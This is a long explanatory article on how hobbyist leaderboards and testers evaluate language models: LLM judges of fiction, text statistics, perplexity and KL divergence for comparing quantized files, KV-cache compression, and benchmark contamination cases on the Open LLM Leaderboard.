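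A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how different the texts are. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum, each pair containing one story with clearly more upvotes than the other. The pairs were balanced for length, because readers had tended to favor the longer story, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the popular story 73% of the time. Small open models did so 56 to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. This matters to hobbyists who would like to run the judge at home as well.

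Fein and colleagues also trained judges on 43,827 other pairs and reached 78% accuracy. They then had one of these judges pick the best and worst of many stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and asked 46 people to compare its picks. People preferred the judge's top choice only 56.4% of the time. Much of what the judge had learned from Reddit upvotes did not carry over to machine-written fiction, which is what role-play leaderboards have to rank.

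The widest gap between human readers and an LLM judge comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length before answering and one from a model without that training. The students gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes, while an LLM judge preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs.

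The researchers had tuned that judge on earlier human ratings of stories, and its scores correlated with those ratings at 0.644, so a judge can match earlier ratings fairly well and still fail on new material. The way wins were counted also exaggerated the difference between the models. The judge scored each story separately on a five-point scale, and the reasoning models led by an average of 0.41 points. Because any lead counted as a full win, this small but consistent advantage gave them nearly every win. An Elo rating built from these results would show an enormous gap between the models, even though human readers saw hardly any difference.

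LLM judges may also favor the style of prose that models write. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge's scores differed from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity, and the judge favored machine-written stories over human ones even though the texts didn't show who wrote them. A general preference for machine-written prose wouldn't change the rankings on a board where every entry is machine-written. But it would skew them if it were stronger for some models' styles than others, for instance if the judge gave lower scores to a fine-tune trained to sound less like a chatbot.

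EQ-Bench, a well-known set of hobbyist leaderboards, relies on such judges. Its emotional-intelligence board puts models through difficult role-plays and computes Elo ratings from the judge's pairwise comparisons, with a 95% interval for each rating. In May 2025 the judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rating predicts which models that judge will favor, and the interval accounts for random variation in the comparisons but not for the judge's biases. Fein and colleagues make the same criticism of the site's creative-writing board, saying it assumes that its judge is reliable.

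EQ-Bench tested candidate judges in an earlier benchmark called Judgemark, described in its *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*. Each judge scored writing by 19 models against 36 narrow criteria, and the results table shows how well its scores matched other rankings, including Chatbot Arena's. A match would show that a judge can recognize a generally strong model, but not necessarily good fiction. EQ-Bench also publishes the stories, which is more useful to a skeptical reader. Its *Sample Outputs* for DeepSeek-R1 names GLM-5.3 as the judge and gives the score for each piece, such as 68.2 for a science-fiction story about mining on Mars. Readers can compare these scores with their own judgment and give the ranking less weight if they disagree.

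### Scoring prose by counting

A writing score can be calculated from statistics about the text, without voters or a judge. The UGI Leaderboard had such a score before its rebuild. Its maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, gave each model a single prompt for a story on a set topic and rated the result from 0 to 1 for quality and for how well it followed the prompt. DontPlanToEnd then computed 13 lexical measures for each story and trained a regression to predict the ratings from them. The simplest kind of regression multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that bring the totals closest to the known ratings. The trained regression can score a new story without anyone reading it.

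Three of the 13 measures appeared on the board. The first was the average similarity between a story's sentences, where lower was better. The second was the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, mainly by counting words of three or more syllables. A higher value counted as better. The third was Yule's K, which rises as a text repeats words more often.

These measures can detect monotonous prose, but they don't measure plot or character. Shuffling a story's sentences would not change its SMOG index or Yule's K, and replacing "said" with "articulated" throughout would raise the SMOG index. DontPlanToEnd wanted the regression to recognize the styles that people like, but because all the ratings came from one person, it could at most learn what DontPlanToEnd liked. The maintainer acknowledged that a score based on one short story would be imperfect. Only the regression's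 output counted towards the main UGI score, so judgments made by reading the stories affected that score only through the regression's training.

*RP-Bench* also reports text statistics for 3,569 replies and presents them as unaffected by a judge's taste. The maintainer acknowledges that these statistics are biased by length, because longer texts repeat more words. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 534 words a reply, about twice the average for all models. It scored worse than average on word variety and repetition, yet people who read whole dialogues ranked it second.

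A ranking that combines several statistics also depends on how much weight each one gets. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested how much 18 models write the stale, repetitive prose that readers call slop. Its tasks were emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat, not fiction, but rankings of fiction involve the same choice of weights. The paper combined four measures into one score and then tried 500 other sets of weights. Mistral Large came out worst in 97% of them, so that result depends little on the weights, but none of the 500 reproduced the full order of the 18 models. The project's website, which uses a different formula and adds crowd votes, ranks Muse Spark 1.1 as the cleanest model, while the paper's formula ranks it seventeenth.

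Roongta and colleagues also measured how varied the vocabulary was, expecting sloppy writing to have less variety. In all four kinds of text, all 18 models used a more varied vocabulary than the human writing they were compared with. Varied vocabulary may still separate a good story from a bad one, but people who run leaderboards can't assume that rewarding it favors more human prose.

### Whose taste the ranking records

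Readers often disagree about fiction, so more votes may not settle most of these problems. The seven students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had an agreement score, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.070, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One student chose the reasoning model in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%. The researchers checked for careless work and concluded that the students were mostly weighing different qualities. Agreement among Gusev's human raters was higher but still low, at 0.25 for conversations in English and 0.34 for those in Russian.

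When voters disagree this much, an average ranking is less useful to any one of them. Roongta and colleagues cite a study in which Garbacea and others worked out a separate ranking for each of 115 arena voters. On average, these personal rankings had a correlation of just 0.04 with the overall one. A ranking based on one person's votes is very noisy, so the true agreement is probably higher, and a different calculation on the same voters gave 0.43. Even at 0.43, a voter's favorite model could be well down the public table.

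LeviTheWeasel, the maintainer, calibrated *RP-Bench* on about a dozen chats by some five role-players, plus the 338 arena voters, and warns that the findings reflect those people's tastes and not "universal RP quality". The dialogue ranking suggests that similar readers, given similar scenarios, will probably prefer the models near the top to those near the bottom. A user with different tastes, or one choosing between the fifth and ninth models, would learn more from trying each for an evening.

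PlotPoints handles the disagreement sensibly by showing human votes, judges' scores and willingness separately. It has grown to 71 models. Its first two voting rounds cover 11 and 20 models, the same numbers as in *RP-Bench*, so the two boards may share data and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

For people who run models at home, the larger gap is in which models get tested. All 20 models on *RP-Bench* are company releases, not hobbyists' fine-tunes. RoleCall Studios runs every model on PlotPoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to models hosted by many companies, to keep conditions comparable. RoleCall Studios would like to add local models and fine-tunes, but each runs with different settings on different machines, and a poor setup could lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Until someone hosts a large number of these models in a consistent way, many of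 those that role-players make for each other will have no votes.

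## Measuring what compression does to a model

To find out how much compression has changed a model, a tester gives the original and the compressed version the same text, and a program measures how far their predictions differ. Hobbyists were doing this by 2023, and the people who publish compressed versions, known as quants, now compete over the results.

### How a quant is made

The maker of a quant, called a quantizer, first converts the developer's files to GGUF, usually at 16 bits per weight. A second program then compresses them. The standard formats, as the software company Quesma explains, store weights in small blocks, each with a shared scale. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.31 and 0.70. With a scale of 0.1, the program can store them as the whole numbers 1, −4, 3 and 7, each of which fits in four bits. When the model runs, the software multiplies these numbers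 by the scale to get 0.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. But if the last weight were 7.0, the scale would have to rise to 1, and the other three weights would round to zero.

Quantizers have two main ways to limit the damage. They can keep more bits for the parts of the model that compression harms most, which is why a "4-bit" file usually contains some weights at 5, 6 or 8 bits. They can also use an importance matrix. They make one by running the original model over a sample of text, called the calibration text, and recording which weights affect the results most. The compression program then preserves those weights more accurately.

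Home computers differ in memory, so quantizers, who compress models, publish them in many sizes. In *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of MiniMax-M2.7 by MiniMaxAI*, bartowski offers 26 versions of a large open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, in sizes from 46.67 to 243.14 gigabytes. Each version has a short rating, such as "Very low quality but surprisingly usable", but no measurement of how far it departs from the original model.

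Different quantizers also publish rival versions of the same size, because they disagree about which parts should get extra bits and which calibration text to use. Even files with the same label can be made differently. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* lists three files of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B called Q4_K_M. The one from Unsloth, a start-up, is 18.49 gigabytes, bartowski's is 19.77, and one from a quantizer called AesSedai is 20.62.

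Publishing quants can bring some money and prestige. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, sponsor the quantizer bartowski, and Unsloth's free quants advertise the company. According to *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, a 2026 issue of Benjamin Marie's newsletter The Kaitchup, quantizers race to publish first because people download the earliest files heavily. A quantizer who spent two days testing before uploading would lose much of the audience.

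### Perplexity and KL divergence

The older measure is perplexity. A program feeds the model a text and notes the probability that the model gave to each token just before seeing it. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *qwen3-4b-lowram-bench*, b4ph measured the perplexity of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The 16-bit version had a perplexity of 13.43. The Q8_0 quant, at about 8 bits, had 13.44, Q4_K_M had 13.73, and Q3_K_M had 15.66. Compressing the 16-bit version to 4 bits therefore raised perplexity by about 2%, while compressing it one step further, to Q3_K_M, raised it by about 17%.

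Perplexity can be used to compare a quantised model with its original, but not to fairly compare models from different families, such as Gemma and Qwen. *MLX Quantisation Ladders* points out that model families split text into tokens differently. Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens and Qwen's has 151,936, so their perplexities are averaged over different units of text.

Even within a family, perplexity can miss a change, because it uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence uses the whole list of candidates. If the original gives each possible token w the probability P(w) and the quant gives it Q(w), the divergence at that position is

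KL = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. Because each term is multiplied by P(w), an error on a token that the original considered likely counts for more than an error on one it had almost ruled out.

A model with a two-word vocabulary shows the difference between the measures. At two positions in a text, the original gives each word a probability of 0.5. The quant is too confident about the correct word at the first position and not confident enough at the second:

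| Position | Original: correct word, other word | Quant: correct word, other word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3125, 0.6875 | 0.076 |

The probabilities of the two correct words multiply to 0.25 for both the original and the quant (0.8 × 0.3125), so both have a perplexity of exactly 2. Compression still changed the model's predictions, as the mean KL divergence of about 0.15 shows.

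The procedure for a real model is the same on a larger scale. To test quants of Qwen3.6-27B, huy-rocks (2026) first ran the original over the Wikipedia text with a llama.cpp tool and saved its predictions to disk. The tool then ran each quant over the same text, compared its predictions with the original's at each position, and averaged the results. Comparing the original with itself is a useful check, since the result should be zero. In one case this check revealed that a program was splitting the text into tokens differently for the two models, which made its comparisons meaningless.

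Some experts think KL divergence adds very little. In *Qwen-3.6 quants* (2026), ikawrakow, who brought the importance matrix to llama.cpp and now maintains a separate version of it, argues that the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities tracks KL divergence almost perfectly. This makes mathematical sense, because both are averages of ln(P/Q). The logarithm of the ratio averages it over the tokens that actually occurred, while KL divergence averages it over all the tokens that could have occurred, weighted by the original's probabilities. If the text is long and its tokens turn up about as often as the original predicts, the two averages should nearly match. They differ in the two-word example because two positions are too few for the errors to average out.

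Figures from Unsloth mostly support ikawrakow. For bartowski's smallest file of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the logarithm of the perplexity ratio is about 0.36, using Unsloth's largest file in place of the original, and the mean KL divergence is 0.35. But the two measures can still rank files of similar quality differently. Of the two Q4_K_M files, Unsloth's has slightly better perplexity (6.605 to 6.610), while bartowski's has slightly better mean KL divergence (0.0182 to 0.0192).

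The match also fails when the test text is unlike what the model itself would write. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, had a perplexity of 9.07 on the Wikipedia text, while one of its 4-bit quants had 8.92. The quant's mean KL divergence of 0.017 on a different text shows that compression changed the model, but the lower perplexity is poor evidence that the change was an improvement. KL divergence is safer for ranking quants because a change can never lower it below zero.

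### From 350 tokens to 250,000

One of the first KL comparisons on a hobbyist forum, in 2023, used Mistral 7B and about 350 tokens of Wikipedia text. On a scale the tester adjusted for readability, the 8-bit quant scored 0.06, Q4_K_M scored 1.0 and Q2_K scored 8.2, so the 2-bit file diverged from the original about eight times as much as the 4-bit file. Later tests found the same order, but a test on so little English prose doesn't measure how a quant handles code, Arabic or a long report.

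By 2026 the tests were much larger. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* compared 53 quants, uploaded by four sources, of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. The test text was about 250,000 tokens long and covered coding, general chat, science, non-Latin scripts, long documents and tool calling, in which a model sends instructions to other software.

Localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* describes a test whose samples are conversations in the format the model would receive in real use, some of them about 30,000 tokens long. At every position, the program collects the 40 most likely tokens from each version of the model. If a token is on only one list, the program estimates its missing probability as about 14% of the lowest probability on the other list. This introduces a small error but avoids storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The site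 also reports top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which the same token is most likely in both versions.

localbench picked as winners the files that no smaller file could beat, a set known as the Pareto frontier. Unsloth and bartowski shared the frontier, and neither led at every size. Eight of the nine files Unsloth made with its own "dynamic" recipe were on it, and the ninth lost to another Unsloth file of the same size. At Q8_0, all four uploaders' files were identical, presumably because that format leaves the quantizer no choices.

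The other two uploaders, lmstudio-community and ggml-org, reached the frontier only with their Q8_0 files, and the site advises readers to avoid them. This advice would affect many people, since lmstudio-community accounted for about a sixth of downloads in the count by Longpre and colleagues. But it rests on three files of one model, because the two groups had uploaded only five files between them and two of those were the identical Q8_0 versions. A file can also miss the frontier by a margin too small for anyone to notice.

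Divergence varied greatly with the type of text. At Q8_0, the mean was 0.069 for science and 0.078 for tool calling, but 0.222 for non-Latin scripts and 0.466 for long documents. Quantizers usually treat Q8_0 as nearly perfect, and tests on short Wikipedia passages often measure a divergence of only 0.01 to 0.03 even for Q4_K_M. Compression may therefore affect someone who summarizes long contracts or writes in Korean more than the usual figures indicate.

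oobabooga (2026), who runs localbench, followed this with 87 quants of Qwen3.6-27B from seven uploaders, but only paying subscribers can see the results. Testing on this scale takes time and hardware, so the charge is understandable. It does mean that most users of those 87 free files can't check how they did.

### Compressing the model's working memory

A model also needs memory for the conversation itself. It stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV (key-value) cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the conversation, and llama.cpp can compress it separately from the weights. An 8-bit cache takes half the memory of the usual 16-bit one, and a 4-bit cache takes a quarter. Many users believed the 8-bit setting was "practically lossless".

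localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* tested that belief on four models. It kept the weights at 16 bits and changed only the cache, so any divergence had to come from the cache. With the 8-bit setting, the two Qwen models had divergences of 0.024 and 0.039. Gemma 4 31B had 0.108, and Gemma 4 26B A4B had 0.377.

The smaller Gemma's lowest divergence for any type of text was 0.214, on science, which is higher than the worst result for either Qwen model at 8 bits, 0.142 on long documents. At 4 bits, the Qwen models' divergences were between 0.087 and 0.117, while the smaller Gemma's reached 1.088, and its most likely token matched the uncompressed model's at only 68% of positions.

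The smaller Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its divergence was 3.5 times that of the ordinary Gemma, and the mixture-of-experts Qwen's was 1.6 times that of the ordinary Qwen. localbench concludes that this design amplifies the damage in Gemma but not in Qwen. It might amplify the damage in both families, but four models are too few to tell.

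A user who picks a good quant and then compresses the cache to fit a longer conversation loses quality from both. The cache setting can also distort a comparison of quants. huy-rocks compressed the cache to 8 bits in every run so that the original model would fit on the graphics card. This probably did little harm because the model was a Qwen, but the same shortcut on Gemma could have changed the results a lot.

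### What an average hides

Most tokens are easy to predict. After "the United States of", almost any quant will predict "America", and thousands of such tokens lower the mean divergence. The 2023 tester noticed this problem and also plotted the 5% of tokens that compression had affected most, where the gaps between quants were much wider.

For example, an 8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B for Apple computers had a mean divergence of 0.014 over a Wikipedia text of 65,536 tokens. The median was 0.0006, and 99% of positions were below 0.03, but the highest value was above 21. These figures imply that the worst 1% of positions produced at least 74% of the mean. If the original model was almost certain of one token, a divergence of 21 means that the 8-bit version gave that token a probability of less than one in a billion.

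One such failure could ruin a line of code or do no harm, depending on where it falls. The maximum is also a poor basis for ranking because it depends on a single position. A plain 4-bit version had a mean eight times as high as the 8-bit version's, but its maximum was only modestly higher, at 26.9 compared with 21.2.

Unsloth prefers the 99.9th percentile, the level that only one position in a thousand exceeds, because it reflects rare failures better than the mean and is steadier than the maximum. The choice of statistic can also change which file ranks first. Unsloth's Q4_K_M of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B does better than bartowski's on the 99.9th percentile (0.548 to 0.577, where lower is better) but worse on the mean. Bartowski's file is over a gigabyte larger, so the two seem about equally good for their size.

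In March 2026, Unsloth changed its method to bring down the maximum as well. The maximum for one popular file, Q4_K_XL, fell by 51%, from 5.894 to 2.877, but the file grew from 19.2 to 20.7 gigabytes. The Q2_K_XL file shrank slightly, and its maximum barely changed, from 8.237 to 8.155. At least some of the improvement in the larger files may have come from their increased size.

### Whether the answers get worse

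Perplexity and KL divergence measure predictions on text that the quant didn't write, so they don't show what happens when it writes a long answer, where an early mistake can lead to others. A changed prediction can also be harmless. One 4-bit quant of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a mean divergence of 0.010, had the same most likely token as the original at 94% of positions. At that rate the two models would seldom write the same hundred tokens in a row, but both might still answer a question correctly.

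Task scores are easier to interpret. When DontPlanToEnd was deciding which quant to use for the UGI Leaderboard, a user in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions* posted results from a 2024 test of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects:

| Quant | Size in gigabytes | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 7.43 | 65.23 |
| Q6_K | 5.73 | 65.06 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.00 | 64.90 |
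| Q4_K_M | 4.30 | 64.64 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.53 | 62.89 |

Going from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M reduced memory use by 42% and lowered the score by 0.59 points. Going further to Q3_K_M lowered it by another 1.75 points. The same user cited a poll of about 3,600 votes comparing answers from different quants, in which preference for the uncompressed model and for a small 4-bit quant differed by only about 3%. Both results support the common advice to use 4 bits and not much lower. But an exam with single-letter answers gives errors little room to build up, and casual voters may not notice a wrong fact.

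Harder tests reveal damage that easy ones can miss. Marie (2026), in *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, tested quantized versions of four Qwen3.5 models on 750 to 998 questions in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The 2-bit versions roughly kept up on the easiest part, a set of mathematics problems, but fell behind on general knowledge and harder reasoning.

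Marie reports the increase in errors instead of the fall in the score. If the original gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the quant gets 85, errors have risen 50%, from 10 to 15. On the Llama figures above, errors rose by 1.7% at Q4_K_M and 6.7% at Q3_K_M. Marie considers changes within about 10% too small to mean much on tests of this size. By that standard, 4-bit quants of Qwen3.5 were generally a safe choice, 3-bit ones were sometimes good enough, and 2-bit ones were worth avoiding except for the largest model.

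That largest model, with 397 billion weights, held up well. The Kaitchup describes a version in which most weights could take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Memory use fell from about 800 gigabytes to about 94, and errors rose by only 18.4%. Marie then gave the same questions to MiniMax M2.5, which quantizers had compressed in broadly the same way. It did much worse, and even some 4-bit versions fell far short of the original, so a rule of thumb learned on one model can fail badly on another.

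Tests like these are slow and expensive. Running just 750 questions on each file took 10 to 20 hours on a rented processor at $2.59 an hour, or about $26 to $52. A KL comparison is much cheaper and covers hundreds of thousands of positions, so it can detect differences between quants that are too small for an exam to measure reliably. It is best for finding which files changed least, but task scores are needed to tell whether the change does any harm. None of these tests checks whether a quant still refuses the same requests as its original.

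### Arguments over the text and the graders

Much of the disagreement among quantizers is about calibration. Unsloth says that testers usually measure quants on Wikipedia in 512-token windows, and that most quantizers calibrate on similar text in similar windows. Unsloth calibrates on long chats and tool calls, and says this is why its files sometimes have worse perplexity. The explanation is convenient for Unsloth, but it is plausible, because an importance matrix protects the weights that matter for the calibration text, so a file should do best on similar text.

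The Qwen3-4B test has this overlap, because b4ph calibrated the importance matrix on one part of the Wikipedia collection and tested on another. The matrix cut perplexity at Q3_K_M from 15.66 to 14.82, which undid 38% of the damage. At Q4_K_M it undid 18%. The calibration and test passages differed, so this wasn't cheating, but the gain might be smaller for someone who uses the model to write Python.

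One remedy is to test on text that no quantizer has seen. The localbench samples suit this purpose because they are varied and aren't the usual Wikipedia articles. A reader asked on the site whether the data could be downloaded. Publishing the samples would make the test easier to game because quantizers could calibrate on them. Publishing the UGI Leaderboard's secret questions would carry a similar risk.

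Unsloth also argues that both measures can mislead, and cites Marie's results for MiniMax M2.5. One of Unsloth's files did better than a rival from AesSedai on coding and general knowledge, despite being 11 gigabytes smaller. Yet AesSedai's file had the lower KL divergence, 0.24 to 0.36, and the lower perplexity, 8.28 to 9.03. (Unsloth's page has the two labels the wrong way round, since a perplexity can't be below 1.)

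The task scores are too imprecise to make this a strong counterexample, because Marie used only 100 coding problems and 500 general-knowledge questions. With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points in each direction. Marie later stopped publishing results for individual benchmarks because the samples were too small.

Quantizers who grade their own files have an interest in the result. Unsloth claims the best results at nearly every size for Qwen3.5, and its figures show a clear lead over bartowski at around 12 to 13 gigabytes. They also show a 24.45-gigabyte file from AesSedai beating a 26.56-gigabyte one from Unsloth on both the mean and the 99.9th percentile. Unsloth deserves credit for publishing results that go against it, and it also released 9 terabytes of experimental files for others to investigate. But the file sizes in its full table match the versions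 it replaced in March 2026, so the scores don't apply to the replacements.

ikawrakow has the same conflict of interest from the other side. *Qwen-3.6 quants* compares ikawrakow's own quants of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with Unsloth's and finds that Unsloth needed an extra 2.8 gibibytes to match a 4-bit file whose perplexity was only 0.14% above the original's. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, a difference of about that size could allow a conversation of 220,000 tokens instead of 32,000. Some of ikawrakow's formats work only in ikawrakow's own version of llama.cpp, so the saving isn't available to everyone. The post also notes that Unsloth's "IQ1_M" file contained no 1-bit weights at all, which anyone can verify by inspecting the file.

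Independent tests are the best check on self-grading, and well-known publishers don't always do best in them. One of Unsloth's files of Qwen3.6-27B for Apple computers, labelled 4-bit, took up 26.19 gigabytes and had a mean divergence of 0.059. An ordinary 6-bit version was smaller, at 22.78 gigabytes, and had half the divergence.

Even careful testers get different numbers for the same file. In the Hugging Face thread *this looks really good on llama.cpp*, a quantizer reported that someone else had measured slightly lower figures for their files, and pointed to differences in hardware and cache settings. Rankings from one tester on one machine are therefore more reliable than a table compiled from several people's posts.

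In November 2026, Unsloth announced that its newest recipe gave 10 to 15% more accuracy than other quants of the same size while using half as many tokens. These gains would be very large for a change in compression alone, so an outside test would be valuable.

### Measurements that led to corrected files

Quantizers have replaced files because users found problems with them. In February 2026, people comparing quants of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B noticed that Unsloth's Q4_K_XL had unusually high perplexity for its size. Unsloth uploaded new versions within days. It also tested 121 configurations and found that MXFP4, a 4-bit format used in some of its files, did much more damage than the standard format in several parts of the model. It then stopped using MXFP4 in its mixed-precision files.

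Some users objected to the explanation, complaining that Unsloth was playing down perplexity and KL divergence while advertising new files that improved both. A founder of Unsloth replied that only the old Q4_K_XL had been affected, and only slightly. The critics had a fair point about the announcement, which didn't clearly say what had been wrong with the earlier file. Their measurements had also found a real weakness, and people who downloaded the file afterwards benefited.

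The clearest case is MiniMax-M2.7, where perplexity tests on some quants stopped with "NaN" ("not a number") because the calculation had broken down. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M2.7-GGUF* describes a check of 53 files from three quantizers. Ten of bartowski's 26 files failed, as did five of Unsloth's 23 and one of AesSedai's four. Most failed at the 32nd chunk of text and one lasted until the 311th, so a test on a single page would have missed them all.

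Strangely, many of the smallest files passed while medium-sized ones failed. Unsloth traced the problem to one part of the model, which failed when stored in either of two common formats. Unsloth thought the likely cause was a bug in llama.cpp that let numbers grow too large for the computer to represent. KL divergence and the other measures had looked normal, so a tester who had abandoned perplexity as out of date would have missed the fault.

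Unsloth replaced its five files, and AesSedai deleted the one that failed. bartowski left the files up and added a warning for people with Nvidia graphics cards, including a setting that avoids the error. The warning lists eight of the ten files that Unsloth had found, but the download table on the same page still marks two of those eight as "recommended".

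## Finding models trained on the test

Testers can compare a quant with the original model, but they have no similar reference for a benchmark score. A model trained on the test questions may score as well as one that can work out the answers. Testers call it contamination when training data contains test questions or close paraphrases of them.

Suppose a model could solve 60% of a test on its own, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it has memorized all of those, it gets 20 points from them and 60% of the other 80, for a score of 68. The eight extra points can move it ahead of many other models.

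Contamination is often accidental. Hobbyists fine-tune on public datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples, and hardly anyone reads every example. Users in the Hugging Face thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* found that two popular datasets included questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. People who trained models on either dataset were probably training them on test questions without knowing it.

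### Flags on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The thread belonged to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face launched in 2023. Staff ran every submitted model through the same tests on the company's computers. More than two million people visited the board in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The company replaced all the tests in June 2024. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced the board's retirement on the site. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

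Any user could report a model by opening a public thread with "[FLAG]" in the title and explaining the suspicion. In unclear cases, staff usually gave the model's author a week to reply. If staff accepted the report, they added the model to a list in the board's code, with a link to the thread. Habib made one such change, *flag model*, in a single line. The board then hid the model unless a visitor chose to see flagged entries, but anyone could still download it. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, authors who thought a flag was wrong could open a thread to defend themselves.

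Staff checked each report by hand, which delayed their other work. In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, CoreyMorris asked for a public list of contaminated models. In response, a staff member ruled out automatic flagging because people might use it against competitors.

A flagged model could still be good, but its score was unreliable. One user in the TruthfulQA thread, who played fantasy games with models, was baffled to learn that the best model they had tried was contaminated. A staff member compared contamination to memorizing the answers to a particular math test, and said it might not matter much for fantasy dialogue.

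### Garrulus, Turdus and their descendants

In January 2024, two models appeared whose author openly admitted to contaminating them. Hromada (2024), in *Turdus*, describes training on altered questions from Winogrande, one of the board's six tests. A Winogrande question is a sentence with a gap and two possible nouns to fill it. Hromada used direct preference optimization, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to each prompt and makes the better one more likely. Garrulus went through the questions twice and Turdus once. The model card compares Turdus with its parent, NeuralMarcoro14-7B, on the other five tests:

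| Test | Parent | Turdus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
| MMLU (many school and college subjects) | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |
| Average | 72.05 | 72.25 | +0.21 |

The evidence for Hromada's claim that training on one test had raised scores on others is mixed. Turdus answered 23 more of ARC's 1,172 questions correctly than its parent. If the two models' results differed on only about 50 questions, luck would be an unlikely explanation for that gain, but if they differed on 200, luck could explain it. Turdus also got 40 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong. The average combines these gains and losses, and its increase of 0.21 points is too small to show that the model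 improved overall.

In *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)*, Hromada asked whether training on one test still counted as contamination if it raised the scores on three others. A staff member replied that a gain from unrelated data would be legitimate, but that training on any of the board's own tests was contamination. Training on reworded questions also counted, even if the only change was from "3" to "three".

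HDiffusion, in *[ flag ] udkai/Garrulus*, asked for a flag partly so that nobody would merge the model by mistake, but people merged it anyway. NexoNimbus-7B included Garrulus, and another user then merged NexoNimbus into a further model. Other merges used Turdus. A merged model can keep some of what its source models memorized. Hobbyists tended to merge the highest-scoring models, so inflated scores made contaminated models more likely to be used in new ones.

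MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed these merges and reported that every 7-billion-parameter model with a higher average score than NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. MichaelKarpe could trace the merges because their creators had named the parent models on the model cards. Staff then flagged the models on the list.

NeuralBeagle14-7B then came under suspicion as well. In rishiraj's thread *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a user traced its ancestry through several merges to Marcoroni-7B-v3, a high-scoring model that many suspected of contamination and that had since disappeared from the site. NeuralBeagle's author, mlabonne, agreed that all these models should be flagged and started building new merges from cleaner ones. But the ancestry was only circumstantial evidence, because nobody had proved that Marcoroni was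 contaminated, and ancestry doesn't show how much of an inflated score survives several rounds of merging.

A user called fblgit, whose own models were among the suspects, objected to what they called a witch hunt. fblgit thought a few leaked arithmetic problems could not add two points on ARC, and that the models had really improved. mlabonne also thought the merges seemed better than uncontaminated models. Both wanted Hugging Face to replace the compromised tests.

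The company did so in June 2024, citing contamination of GSM8K and TruthfulQA as one of its reasons. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change, says that some models moved up to 59 places. Contamination can't explain all of that movement, because the new tests were harder and covered different skills. The old GSM8K test had also cut off answers at the first colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of models that began with "Let's reason step by step:".

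### Homer and the five-word test

The new tests included the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics. In November 2024, fblgit alleged in *FLAG* that Homer-v0.5, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, had been trained on MATH test questions. According to fblgit, the model's MATH score had risen by 30% while its other scores had dropped.

fblgit's evidence came from a method described by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*. The program joins each question to its answer and picks five places in the text. At each place, it gives the model everything up to that point and checks whether the model continues with exactly the next five words (strictly, tokens). A model that has memorized the text should succeed more often. fblgit posted these results:

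| Model | Exact continuations, MATH test questions (%) | Exact continuations, MATH training questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Homer-v0.5 | 38.77 | 47.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base for comparison | 37.53 | 46.37 |
| Cybertron v4, fblgit's own model | 37.43 | 46.05 |

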